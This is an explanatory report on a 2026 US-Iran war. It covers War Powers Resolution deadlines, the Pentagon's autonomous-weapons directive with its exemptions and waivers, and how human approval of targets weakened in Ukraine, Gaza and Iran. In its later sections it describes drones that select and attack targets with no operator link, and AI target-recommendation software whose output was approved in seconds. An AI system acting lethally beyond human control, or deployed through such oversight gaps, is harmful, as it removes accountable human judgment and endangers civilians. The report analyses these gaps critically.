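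In mid-June, American and Iranian officials announced a preliminary agreement to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026). The two governments followed it with a memorandum on June 17. The Senate then adopted the House's measure, H. Con. Res. 86, on June 23. It was the first time in the War Powers Resolution's 53 years that Congress had completed an order to withdraw under section 5(c).

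The next day the Senate rejected a similar joint resolution. Trump could ignore the measure the Senate had already approved, but this one could have become binding, and he would have had to veto it. Between the two votes, Trump had met Republican senators and complained angrily about the first. Two Republicans changed sides and said they wanted to give the negotiations room, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). That was a defensible reason while the memorandum was only a week old.

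Trump did ignore it. Bridgeman and Finucane argued, in Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, that the vote still weakened his legal position. They relied on Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion on President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, less certain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Presidents have usually defended their wars by pointing to congressional silence, which Trump could no longer do. The vote also removes the objection that defeated the 1990 lawsuit over Iraq, when Judge Harold Greene said that a majority of Congress had not yet taken a position, though someone would still need standing to sue.

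### A second sixty days

The June agreement soon broke down. By late June the United States had struck Iran again after accusing it of attacking a cargo ship, and Iran had attacked American sites in the Gulf, as The Straits Times' *Iran says US violated peace deal, as both sides trade fire* (2026) reported. Iran then hit more commercial ships, and on July 7 the United States carried out a larger wave of strikes. In a letter dated July 10, Trump notified Congress that military action had resumed. He called the strikes "defensive" and "limited", and cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and his responsibility to protect Americans and American interests. He wrote that forces were ready to take further action to ensure that Iran's government "ceases being a threat". On July 13 he announced he was reinstating the blockade.

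The administration treated the renewed fighting as a new conflict with its own 60-day limit (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). According to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (Rep. Larson's office, 2026), Trump also used the claim of a new conflict to justify disregarding the June order to withdraw. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced another war powers resolution on July 22.

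There are at least three ways to count the days. The critics count continuously from the March 2 report. Hegseth's word "pauses" suggests that the count stopped at day 36 and should have resumed on July 7 with 24 days left. In July the administration adopted the reading that the ceasefire ended the first count and the July 10 letter started a new one.

| Reading | Days counted by May 1 | Deadline | Days counted by September 24 |
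|---|---|---|---|
| The count never stopped | 60 | May 1 | 206 |
| The ceasefire paused the count | 36 | July 31 | 115 |
| The July letter began a new count | 36, then canceled | September 8 | 76 |

The thirty extra days for a safe withdrawal would move the deadlines to May 31, August 30 and October 8. Trump was still saying in November that the war would continue, so the deadline had passed under all three readings, unless another pause had stopped the count again. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) described a further truce in August, which also failed to produce a lasting agreement. If every truce cancels the days already used, a president can fight for years by pausing about every eight weeks.

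July 7 is also hard to justify as the restart date. If the airstrikes of May 7 had counted as new hostilities, a report would have been due by May 9 and the sixty days would have ended on July 8, the day after the strikes that Trump did report. In both May and July, the United States bombed Iranian territory in response to trouble in the strait. The clearest difference is that in July Trump had declared the ceasefire "OVER".

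The June memorandum offers a better argument for a new count. By then the two governments had agreed to stop fighting, and Trump had apparently lifted the blockade, since he later reinstated it. An outside observer might reasonably have called the July strikes the start of a new war. But June 17 was day 107, 47 days past the deadline. A president who ends hostilities that late has already broken the rule, and it would be odd if ending them then gave him another sixty days.

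Trump had precedents for restarting the count. Besides Reagan's separate reports on the Persian Gulf, Barack Obama filed almost weekly reports on strikes against the Islamic State in August and September 2014, before his lawyers decided that Congress's 2001 law against al-Qaeda covered the campaign. Biden filed a series of reports on strikes against Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024. Reagan's clashes with Iran, however, ended within hours, and he sometimes told Congress that he considered the matter closed. In 2026, thousands of troops stayed in place between rounds of fighting and spent much of that time enforcing a blockade.

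Some conservatives also rejected the theory. One, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *'Not How It Works'*, said the Resolution does not give the president "a 'free' 60 days". This objection applies however the 60 days are counted, because if Trump had no authority to start the war, he was acting unlawfully from the first day.

### From September to late November

On September 24 the Senate rejected another resolution directing Trump to end the war, 49 to 50. The House had already passed it with seven Republican votes. Four Republican senators supported it: Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis, who had not previously voted to end the war. John Fetterman was the only Democrat to vote against it. Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, was absent, but her vote would only have produced a tie for Vance to break. DeCamp notes that the defeat did not repeal the June order, so Congress remained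 formally on record as having directed a withdrawal.

The same day, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported, NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued to have the war declared unconstitutional. Meeks had announced a resolution urging the House speaker to sue the administration for disobeying H. Con. Res. 86, according to Demand Progress, a group campaigning against the war. Individual members of Congress have almost no chance of getting standing. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that Congress as an institution might have a case, and that a service member sent to fight would have the best one. Bridgeman added that Trump's own admission about February 28 would spare a judge from defining hostilities, the problem that troubled Judge Silberman in the Kosovo case.

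Republicans lost control of both houses in the November 3 elections, and Trump acknowledged that the war had contributed to the defeat. According to Zengerle (2026), in *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, he also insisted that he had won the war and that it would go on. On November 19 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject another resolution that the House had passed. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* lists only three Republicans in favor this time, not including Tillis.

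The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) wrote on November 24, day 267 by the critics' count, that the war was still under way. He expects that Trump could still veto a bill that deals only with the war, even with comfortable Democratic majorities in both houses, and thinks opponents will have to find legislation that Trump wants enough to sign. A funding bill is the obvious candidate, because Trump has asked for $67 billion for the war, on top of a rise in the defense budget from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion, and the current government funding law expires on December 11.

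### The four measures applied

The trigger was wider than in any earlier episode since 1973. Section 2(c) recognizes an attack on the country or its forces, and even the broad 2016 definition of imminence included the likelihood of an attack as a factor. Finucane said officials had declined to substantiate any imminent threat from Iran before the February strikes. In July there had at least been attacks on merchant ships, but Trump also claimed the right to continue until Iran's government was no longer a threat. No particular event would show that this had happened, and a president could have made the same claim about Iran in most years since 1979.

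Trump decided whether there was an emergency, as earlier presidents had, but now the president also decided when the hostilities ended and when they began again. One official's statement was enough to exclude the bombing of a foreign port in the May 7 strikes from the count of days. Congress could have set the dates by law, as it did for Lebanon in 1983, but only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority.

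The record on timing is mixed. Trump sent the first Iran report within 48 hours and the July one about a day late, and other presidents have done much worse. But the arguments for ignoring the deadline came just as it arrived or shortly afterwards, in November 2025 for the boats and on April 30 and May 1 for Iran. An official who had believed all along that a ceasefire stops the count could have told Congress so on April 7. The administration also changed its description of the boat strikes between September and November, although the strikes had not changed.

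Trump lost votes by breaking the rule, but he faced no legal penalty. No court stopped the war, no official lost their job over the missed deadline, and the first withdrawal order in the Resolution's history did not affect the fighting. Voters punished his party in the November elections, but those elections would have been held whether or not he obeyed. Opponents still have one sanction that does not require his signature. A bill to fund the war needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block the $67 billion even before the new Congress meets.

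## 2012 to 2025: the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its exceptions

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other country had yet published such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed the current version in January 2023. Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, as Senator Gallego (2026) notes in a letter. Bills in Congress would put parts of the policy into law.

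Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

Senior officers have often believed the rule is stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said the military had no authority "to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said current policy required a person to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, corrected them both in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous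 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). Pelini's mistake was more surprising because the directive exempts many defenses against drones, his own field, even from senior review. Horowitz adds that many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons altogether.

The misunderstanding makes erosion harder to judge. If the military fields a weapon that fires without a person's approval, many people will wrongly think it has abandoned the directive.

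### Senior review, step by step

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to pass realistic tests and a legal review. Senior review comes on top of these.

The first review comes before formal development, which for most programs begins after the preliminary design review. Research, experiments and early prototypes come before that point, and Horowitz stresses that the directive does not restrict them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all verify that:

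- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for more input;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity minimize failures and their consequences;
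- the service has planned realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to the weapon;
- any AI in the weapon will follow the Pentagon's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the other two officials sign again. They check many of the same points, but now tests must have assessed how reliable the weapon is under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators need suitable training, controls they can readily understand, and a clear procedure for switching functions off. The service must also be able to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make the weapon fail, and lawyers must have finished their full review.

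The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the military acquired it. Calling a weapon a prototype therefore does not let a service send it to war without the second review.

A service must put an approved weapon through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Allen had asked in 2022 whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would require new reviews. Under the 2023 wording, not every retraining does, but someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

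Allen called the process "incredibly rigorous" and counted eleven requirements in the 2012 version, five before development and six before fielding. The 2023 version has fourteen, yet Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist based on rules that already existed. Both could be right, since any decent weapon should be able to meet most of these standards, but it is harder to get three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to sign that it has.

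### Weapons that never need senior review

The directive exempts four categories of weapon from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers.
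3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

Weapons in the second and third categories may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people, as targets. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

The second exemption has something like an emergency trigger, since it requires local defense against a sudden or massed attack. The third, which the Pentagon added in 2023 for defending drones, does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be sudden or massed. The drafters may have thought that the word "defending" was enough of a limit. But it is strange that the exemption for protecting drones is broader than the one for protecting people, since the military can lose a drone without losing a crew.

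Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category. This safeguard is important because many weapons can switch between modes. However, the service that wants a weapon is apparently the first to judge which category it belongs to. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible for deciding when a review is necessary.

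### The waiver for urgent military need

A waiver from the deputy secretary removes both the officials' signatures and the checks they would have made. The directive doesn't define "urgent military need", sets no end date for a waiver, and requires no report, renewal or review afterwards. The deputy secretary can waive even the review required before development, when there is no finished weapon to send to anyone.

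The waiver clause covers only senior review. The service must still design the weapon to allow appropriate human judgment, test it realistically and train its operators. Commanders must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. After a waiver, though, the three officials no longer check that the service has met the design, testing and training requirements.

Whether a waiver can remove legal review is less clear. In 2012 the Department of Defense barred waivers of the legal review requirement, but in 2023 it dropped that protection from the waiver clause. A separate paragraph of the directive still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The department has also told researchers in Stockholm that its general policy is to review the legality of weapons it intends to buy. A weapon that receives a waiver should therefore still get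 a legal review. The Pentagon's general counsel might no longer be guaranteed a part in it, because the directive ties the general counsel's role in reviewing a particular weapon to that weapon's submission for senior review.

In December 2024, Congress passed a law requiring annual reports to its defense committees through 2029, with the first due by December 31, 2025. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, have refused or are still reviewing, and any that received a waiver, according to the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A year after that law passed, Congress separately required that it be notified of each waiver within 30 days.

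Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found in *The NDAA*, a study of the annual defense bill, that the Pentagon does not have to update Congress if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first reported. They also found that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later annual reports.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That is a fair description of the main standard and the basic procedure, but the exceptions changed more.

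| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Military officer who must approve | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Who may request a waiver | The two under secretaries and the chairman who conduct the review | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review | Protected in the waiver clause | Required elsewhere in the directive |
| Exempt defense of bases and crewed ships or vehicles | Fixed defense of a base, or weapons on board | Also weapons located elsewhere but connected by a network |
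| Defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review required | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | Sentence removed |

The change in who may request a waiver could matter a good deal. The 2012 text lists the three reviewing officials together, joined by "and", so the natural reading is that all three had to agree to bypass their own review. Under the 2023 text, one under secretary can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver even if the other reviewers object. Two of the four officials who may ask are responsible for developing or buying weapons, so they are the most likely to feel pressure from a delayed program.

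The loss of the communications rule probably matters less, because a drone designed to begin choosing its own targets when its radio link fails has an autonomous mode and would need senior review anyway. But the old rule set a design requirement for what must not happen when a link fails, while the new exemption depends on what the military intends the weapon to do.

Other changes made the rule stricter. Officials must now check that a weapon stays within its intended area as well as its intended time, and they must explicitly consider risks to non-targets. The Pentagon published all of these changes. Some widened the exceptions, but they did so by amending the rule, so they do not count as erosion in the sense used here.

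### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart with four questions. Is the weapon covered by an earlier approval, or intended only for semi-autonomous use? Does it defend a crewed platform or staffed base, under supervision, against sudden or massed attacks by materiel? Does it defend uncrewed vehicles in a similar way? Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? If any answer is yes, the program follows the ordinary rules for acquiring weapons; otherwise, it goes to senior review.

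**A ship's close-in gun.** Suppose the Navy proposes a new gun like the Phalanx. The answer to the first question is no because the gun has an automatic mode, but the answer to the second is yes, so the gun would be exempt, as the Phalanx is. If the Navy put it on an uncrewed ship, it would be exempt under the third question, whereas in 2012 it would have needed review. A crewed speedboat presumably counts as materiel too, so an exempt weapon can still kill people as long as it is aimed at their boat.

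The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a **loitering munition that hunts radars**. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, and then homes in on the source and attacks it. An American version would be autonomous under the directive, since the library specifies types of radar and nobody picks out the particular one. It carries explosives and is made for attack, so all four answers appear to be no. The three officials would have to consider, for example, what happens if the enemy has put its radar beside a hospital.

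But a service might try to answer the third question differently. If an operator could call the munition off, the service could describe the munition's purpose as protecting American drones from the missiles those radars guide. This would be a strained reading of "defending", but the text does not rule it out.

**A drone swarm that targets people.** Suppose the drones search an area for people who look like enemy fighters and attack them without further approval. The answer to the first question is no, because an operator has not selected the individuals or a specific group. The answers to the second and third are also no, even if the swarm is guarding a base, because people are not materiel. The swarm is lethal, so it needs senior review, but the directive does not prohibit such a weapon, and the deputy secretary could waive the review.

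The same drones might avoid senior review if a person had to approve every target. Tan's example is the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Whether such a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military chooses to use it. Removing the approval step would require senior review, but an outsider watching the drone fly might not know whether anyone had done so.

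The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is uncertain even when an operator chooses the target. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected a specific group, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous, but the drones must now determine which tanks in the area belonged to it. The directive has no rule for how long a selected group still counts as the same one.

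### What is known about its use

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In 2022 Allen wrote that no Pentagon organization had even tried to get a weapon through the review.

Officials became less forthcoming after the revision. Asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through review, a Pentagon official told campaigners he could not comment on individual systems. That August an unnamed senior official said, "We have started that process", but added that it was not unclassified. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that other officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. They gave no reason for being more secretive than in 2019. By then Hicks had announced Replicator,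 a program to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. In November, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

The Congressional Research Service also changed how it described the American arsenal. In May 2023 it wrote that the United States did not currently have any "lethal autonomous weapon systems", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator. By January 2025 it had softened this to "not known to currently have". In March 2026 it wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing such weapons or had already done so. It also asked in the 2025 edition whether Congress should "initiate or accelerate" their development, and in the 2026 edition whether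 Congress should "slow or accelerate" it. The word "slow" implies that development had begun, but these may be the edits of a careful analyst who knew no more than other outsiders.

There are at least three ways to explain why nobody has publicly identified a weapon that went through senior review.

Allen thought that perhaps the best proof of the rule's strictness was that no one had tried to get a weapon approved. In his view, program managers looked at the requirements and designed weapons that did not need approval. He may be partly right, but confusion could also explain why no one tried. Officers who wrongly believed that the directive banned a weapon would not have asked for permission to build it, however easy the review was.

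The rule may also have applied to very few weapons. Most American weapons were semi-autonomous, defensive or still at the research stage, and none of those needed senior review. This is consistent with the spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had been "required" to undergo it. The military already had the Phalanx and similar defenses, and it had less need for autonomous attack weapons before the war in Ukraine showed how easily jamming can cut off a remotely piloted drone.

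A more suspicious explanation is that officials used waivers without disclosing them, but there is no public evidence that anyone has ever granted one. Secret waivers would also be hard to reconcile with Allen's account of an arsenal for which nobody had sought approval. The 2019 statement does not strictly rule them out, because a weapon with a waiver does not have to undergo review either. Until the end of 2024, no law specifically required the Pentagon to list waivers for Congress.

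For the years up to 2022, the rule's narrow scope is probably the best explanation, though officers who thought the rule was stricter than it was probably contributed. There is too little evidence from the years since to choose between explanations. If reviews have begun, as the unnamed official suggested, the Pentagon may have approved several weapons, refused them all or waived the process. As of July 2026, Tan knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but noted that the Pentagon had never directly denied it.

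The annual reports should let members of the defense committees count reviews and waivers. The reports can include a classified annex, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them. They will not show Congress or the public how many programs a service has classed as exempt, or how broadly it has interpreted "defending" and "time-critical". There is also no published baseline from the early years to compare those interpretations with.

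### The argument over the gaps

Human Rights Watch thinks the directive is inadequate because it does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It wants a prohibition on weapons that target people and on weapons that work without meaningful human control. It accepts that the exemption for defending against attacks by materiel "may be legitimate", but objects that a weapon for killing people needs only a review that an official can waive. It also points out that the directive binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

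Horowitz answers that the directive already excludes weapons the military could not use lawfully, because every weapon must pass a legal review. He thinks it would be easier to show that an algorithm can recognize a ship or an airplane than that it can tell whether a person is a combatant, so a weapon that had to identify combatants would have difficulty passing the review. His prediction is reasonable for present technology, but it gives less assurance than a ban because the algorithms may improve and the review can be waived.

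The two sides also disagree about the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch complains that the Pentagon has not explained what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. One standard cannot fit every weapon, because a gun that has seconds to stop a missile needs a different rule from a drone that can wait for hours. But that does not justify keeping secret the level of judgment the Pentagon has accepted for a particular weapon.

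Some of the dispute is about smaller changes in wording. The 2012 text said testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text says it will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Human Rights Watch considers this weaker, though no test can rule out every failure. The group is more worried about the new definition of the "unintended engagements" that the directive is meant to prevent. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operator had not meant to target. The new one refers to force "against" them, which might exclude a strike that hits its intended target but also damages a nearby water supply. A Pentagon official replied that the change was supposed to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the narrower reading is possible but not the obvious one.

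Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association suggested to Breaking Defense that the extra detail in the 2023 version might be "a green light" for commanders and project managers, because they now know what they have to do to get a weapon approved. Horowitz would not regard that as a criticism, because he wants the military to develop autonomous weapons faster. He argues that extra review by senior officials makes troops more willing to trust the weapons.

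But his defense of the review makes the waiver harder to justify. If the officials ask only for evidence that the service must produce for every weapon anyway, skipping the review should save little more than the time it takes to collect three signatures. A waiver saves much more time when the service hasn't finished the tests or training, which the directive requires even after a waiver, and in those cases the deputy secretary would have the most reason to want a second opinion.

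## 2022 to 2026: what war has done to human approval of targets

Senior officials review a weapon before it reaches the troops. In war, control depends mainly on the people who approve targets, and they may be hurried, tired or cut off from the weapon. Human approval can therefore weaken without anyone signing a waiver or claiming an exemption.

In Ukraine, some drones have apparently begun choosing their own targets. In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets, and critics doubt that the people who approved them had enough time or information. David Deptula, a retired American general quoted by Task & Purpose, sees a critical line between AI "supporting the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and "controlling" it. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons, so it barely addresses software that only recommends targets.

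### Ukraine: attacks that continue without a pilot

Pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine by radio or fiber-optic cable. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just as the drone nears its target. Both armies responded with software for the final approach, which soldiers call the "last mile". The pilot picks a target, and the drone locks onto it and continues the attack even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies wanted the software.

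With last-mile software, a person still approves the target, much as with a "fire and forget" missile. But the pilot may then be unable to call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the target. Lost contact works as an unwritten exception, because the attack goes ahead without the pilot's usual supervision. Designers could make a drone abort when its link fails, but the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, concedes that lost communications are the strongest case for removing people. It also notes that mistakes are most dangerous then, since nobody can recall the weapon.

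As an emergency trigger, lost contact has an obvious weakness. The enemy controls it, and near the front it may occur on most flights.

Russia seems to have gone further. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, its operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station, where it was supposed to find its own exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons Ukrainian investigators gave for thinking that no pilot was involved:

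- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation, and its code indicated which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

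This evidence is fairly strong, although most of it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

People chose the gas station, and the drone hit a wall on the way there, so it would be misleading to say that the drone decided to kill the victims. But nobody could have stopped it, because it had no antenna. A last-mile drone acts alone if its link fails, whereas this one had no link at all. Acting alone had been an exception for lost contact, but it had become the ordinary way of operating.

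Ukraine has run similar trials. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that about two years ago it sent ten small drones toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The only source for this account is the company, which sells drones, and the test was done only once. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

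*Ukranian Drones*, an undated account of the war, reports that drones under full human control are still far more common than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. One reason may be that pilots are better at finding targets. A Ukrainian named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because soldiers camouflage them. That limits autonomy for now, but better software could change it. Pilots have also become prime targets, which gives both armies another reason to do without them.

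This evidence shows how strong the pressure is to drop human approval of targets, but it does not show a written American rule eroding, because the American directive does not bind Russia or Ukraine. The United States removed the directive's sentence about lost communications in 2023, before its forces had fought a war under such heavy jamming.

### Gaza: twenty seconds

The best-known account of hurried approval is Yuval Abraham's report on "Lavender", which the magazine *+972* published in April 2024. Lavender was software that Israeli intelligence used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system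 was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

If both numbers are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of those mistakes, because it does not show whether a man belongs to Hamas.

The same officers said that after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. In December 2024 the *New York Times* separately reported that an order issued on the day of the attack let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said that its forces had followed the law.

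The military disputes the account of Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to establish that it is lawful.

Outsiders cannot fully resolve this disagreement, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its approval records. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. If both are telling the truth, this is close to erosion as defined here, because the rules still required a check but officers spent only a few seconds on it. By contrast, commanders apparently loosened the civilian-harm limits by order, which changed the rule itself, and they did not tell the public.

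In either case a person approved the strike. Lavender did not fire anything, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected it.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran was faster. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, an average of about 430 a day. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. KTVZ describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for commanders. He said people had previously done this by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

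Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI sifts the data and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. No public evidence contradicts him, but it is unclear how much the people making those decisions could check.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping". A single reviewer would indeed have only about 43 seconds per target in a twelve-hour shift. But a hundred reviewers would have ten targets each, and the Pentagon has not said how many people did the work. Planners had also been developing targets in Iran for years, so people may have approved many of them before the war, without hurrying. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports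 that planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, which greatly enlarged the database that people had to review. The number of strikes alone therefore cannot show how carefully people reviewed the targets.

The House committee and the Pentagon office that might have found out were not well placed to do so. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told reporters that they lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI in Iran. "My plate is full already," said the chairman, Mike Rogers, in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, from a congressional audit, that the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions when the war began.

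### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

American responsibility for the strike on the school is well supported, but the government had not officially accepted it as of June, according to Airwars. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The investigators submitted their findings in April. In July Donald Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and AP (2026) described an "accountability vacuum". In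 a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said the military had delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

AI's role is much less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes the same investigation, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline goes further by naming only AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October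 that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, and the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry.

These accounts could all be true. If a database still listed the building as part of a base, software could recommend it and a person could approve it, both relying on the same old entry. The approval would then add no protection, however long the review took, unless the reviewer checked another source. Available satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school. An analyst had also left a note about it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

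The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software's warnings were sound and people overrode them because they were in a hurry. That looks more like a failure of command than of AI, although commanders might have felt less hurried without the means to strike a thousand targets in a day.

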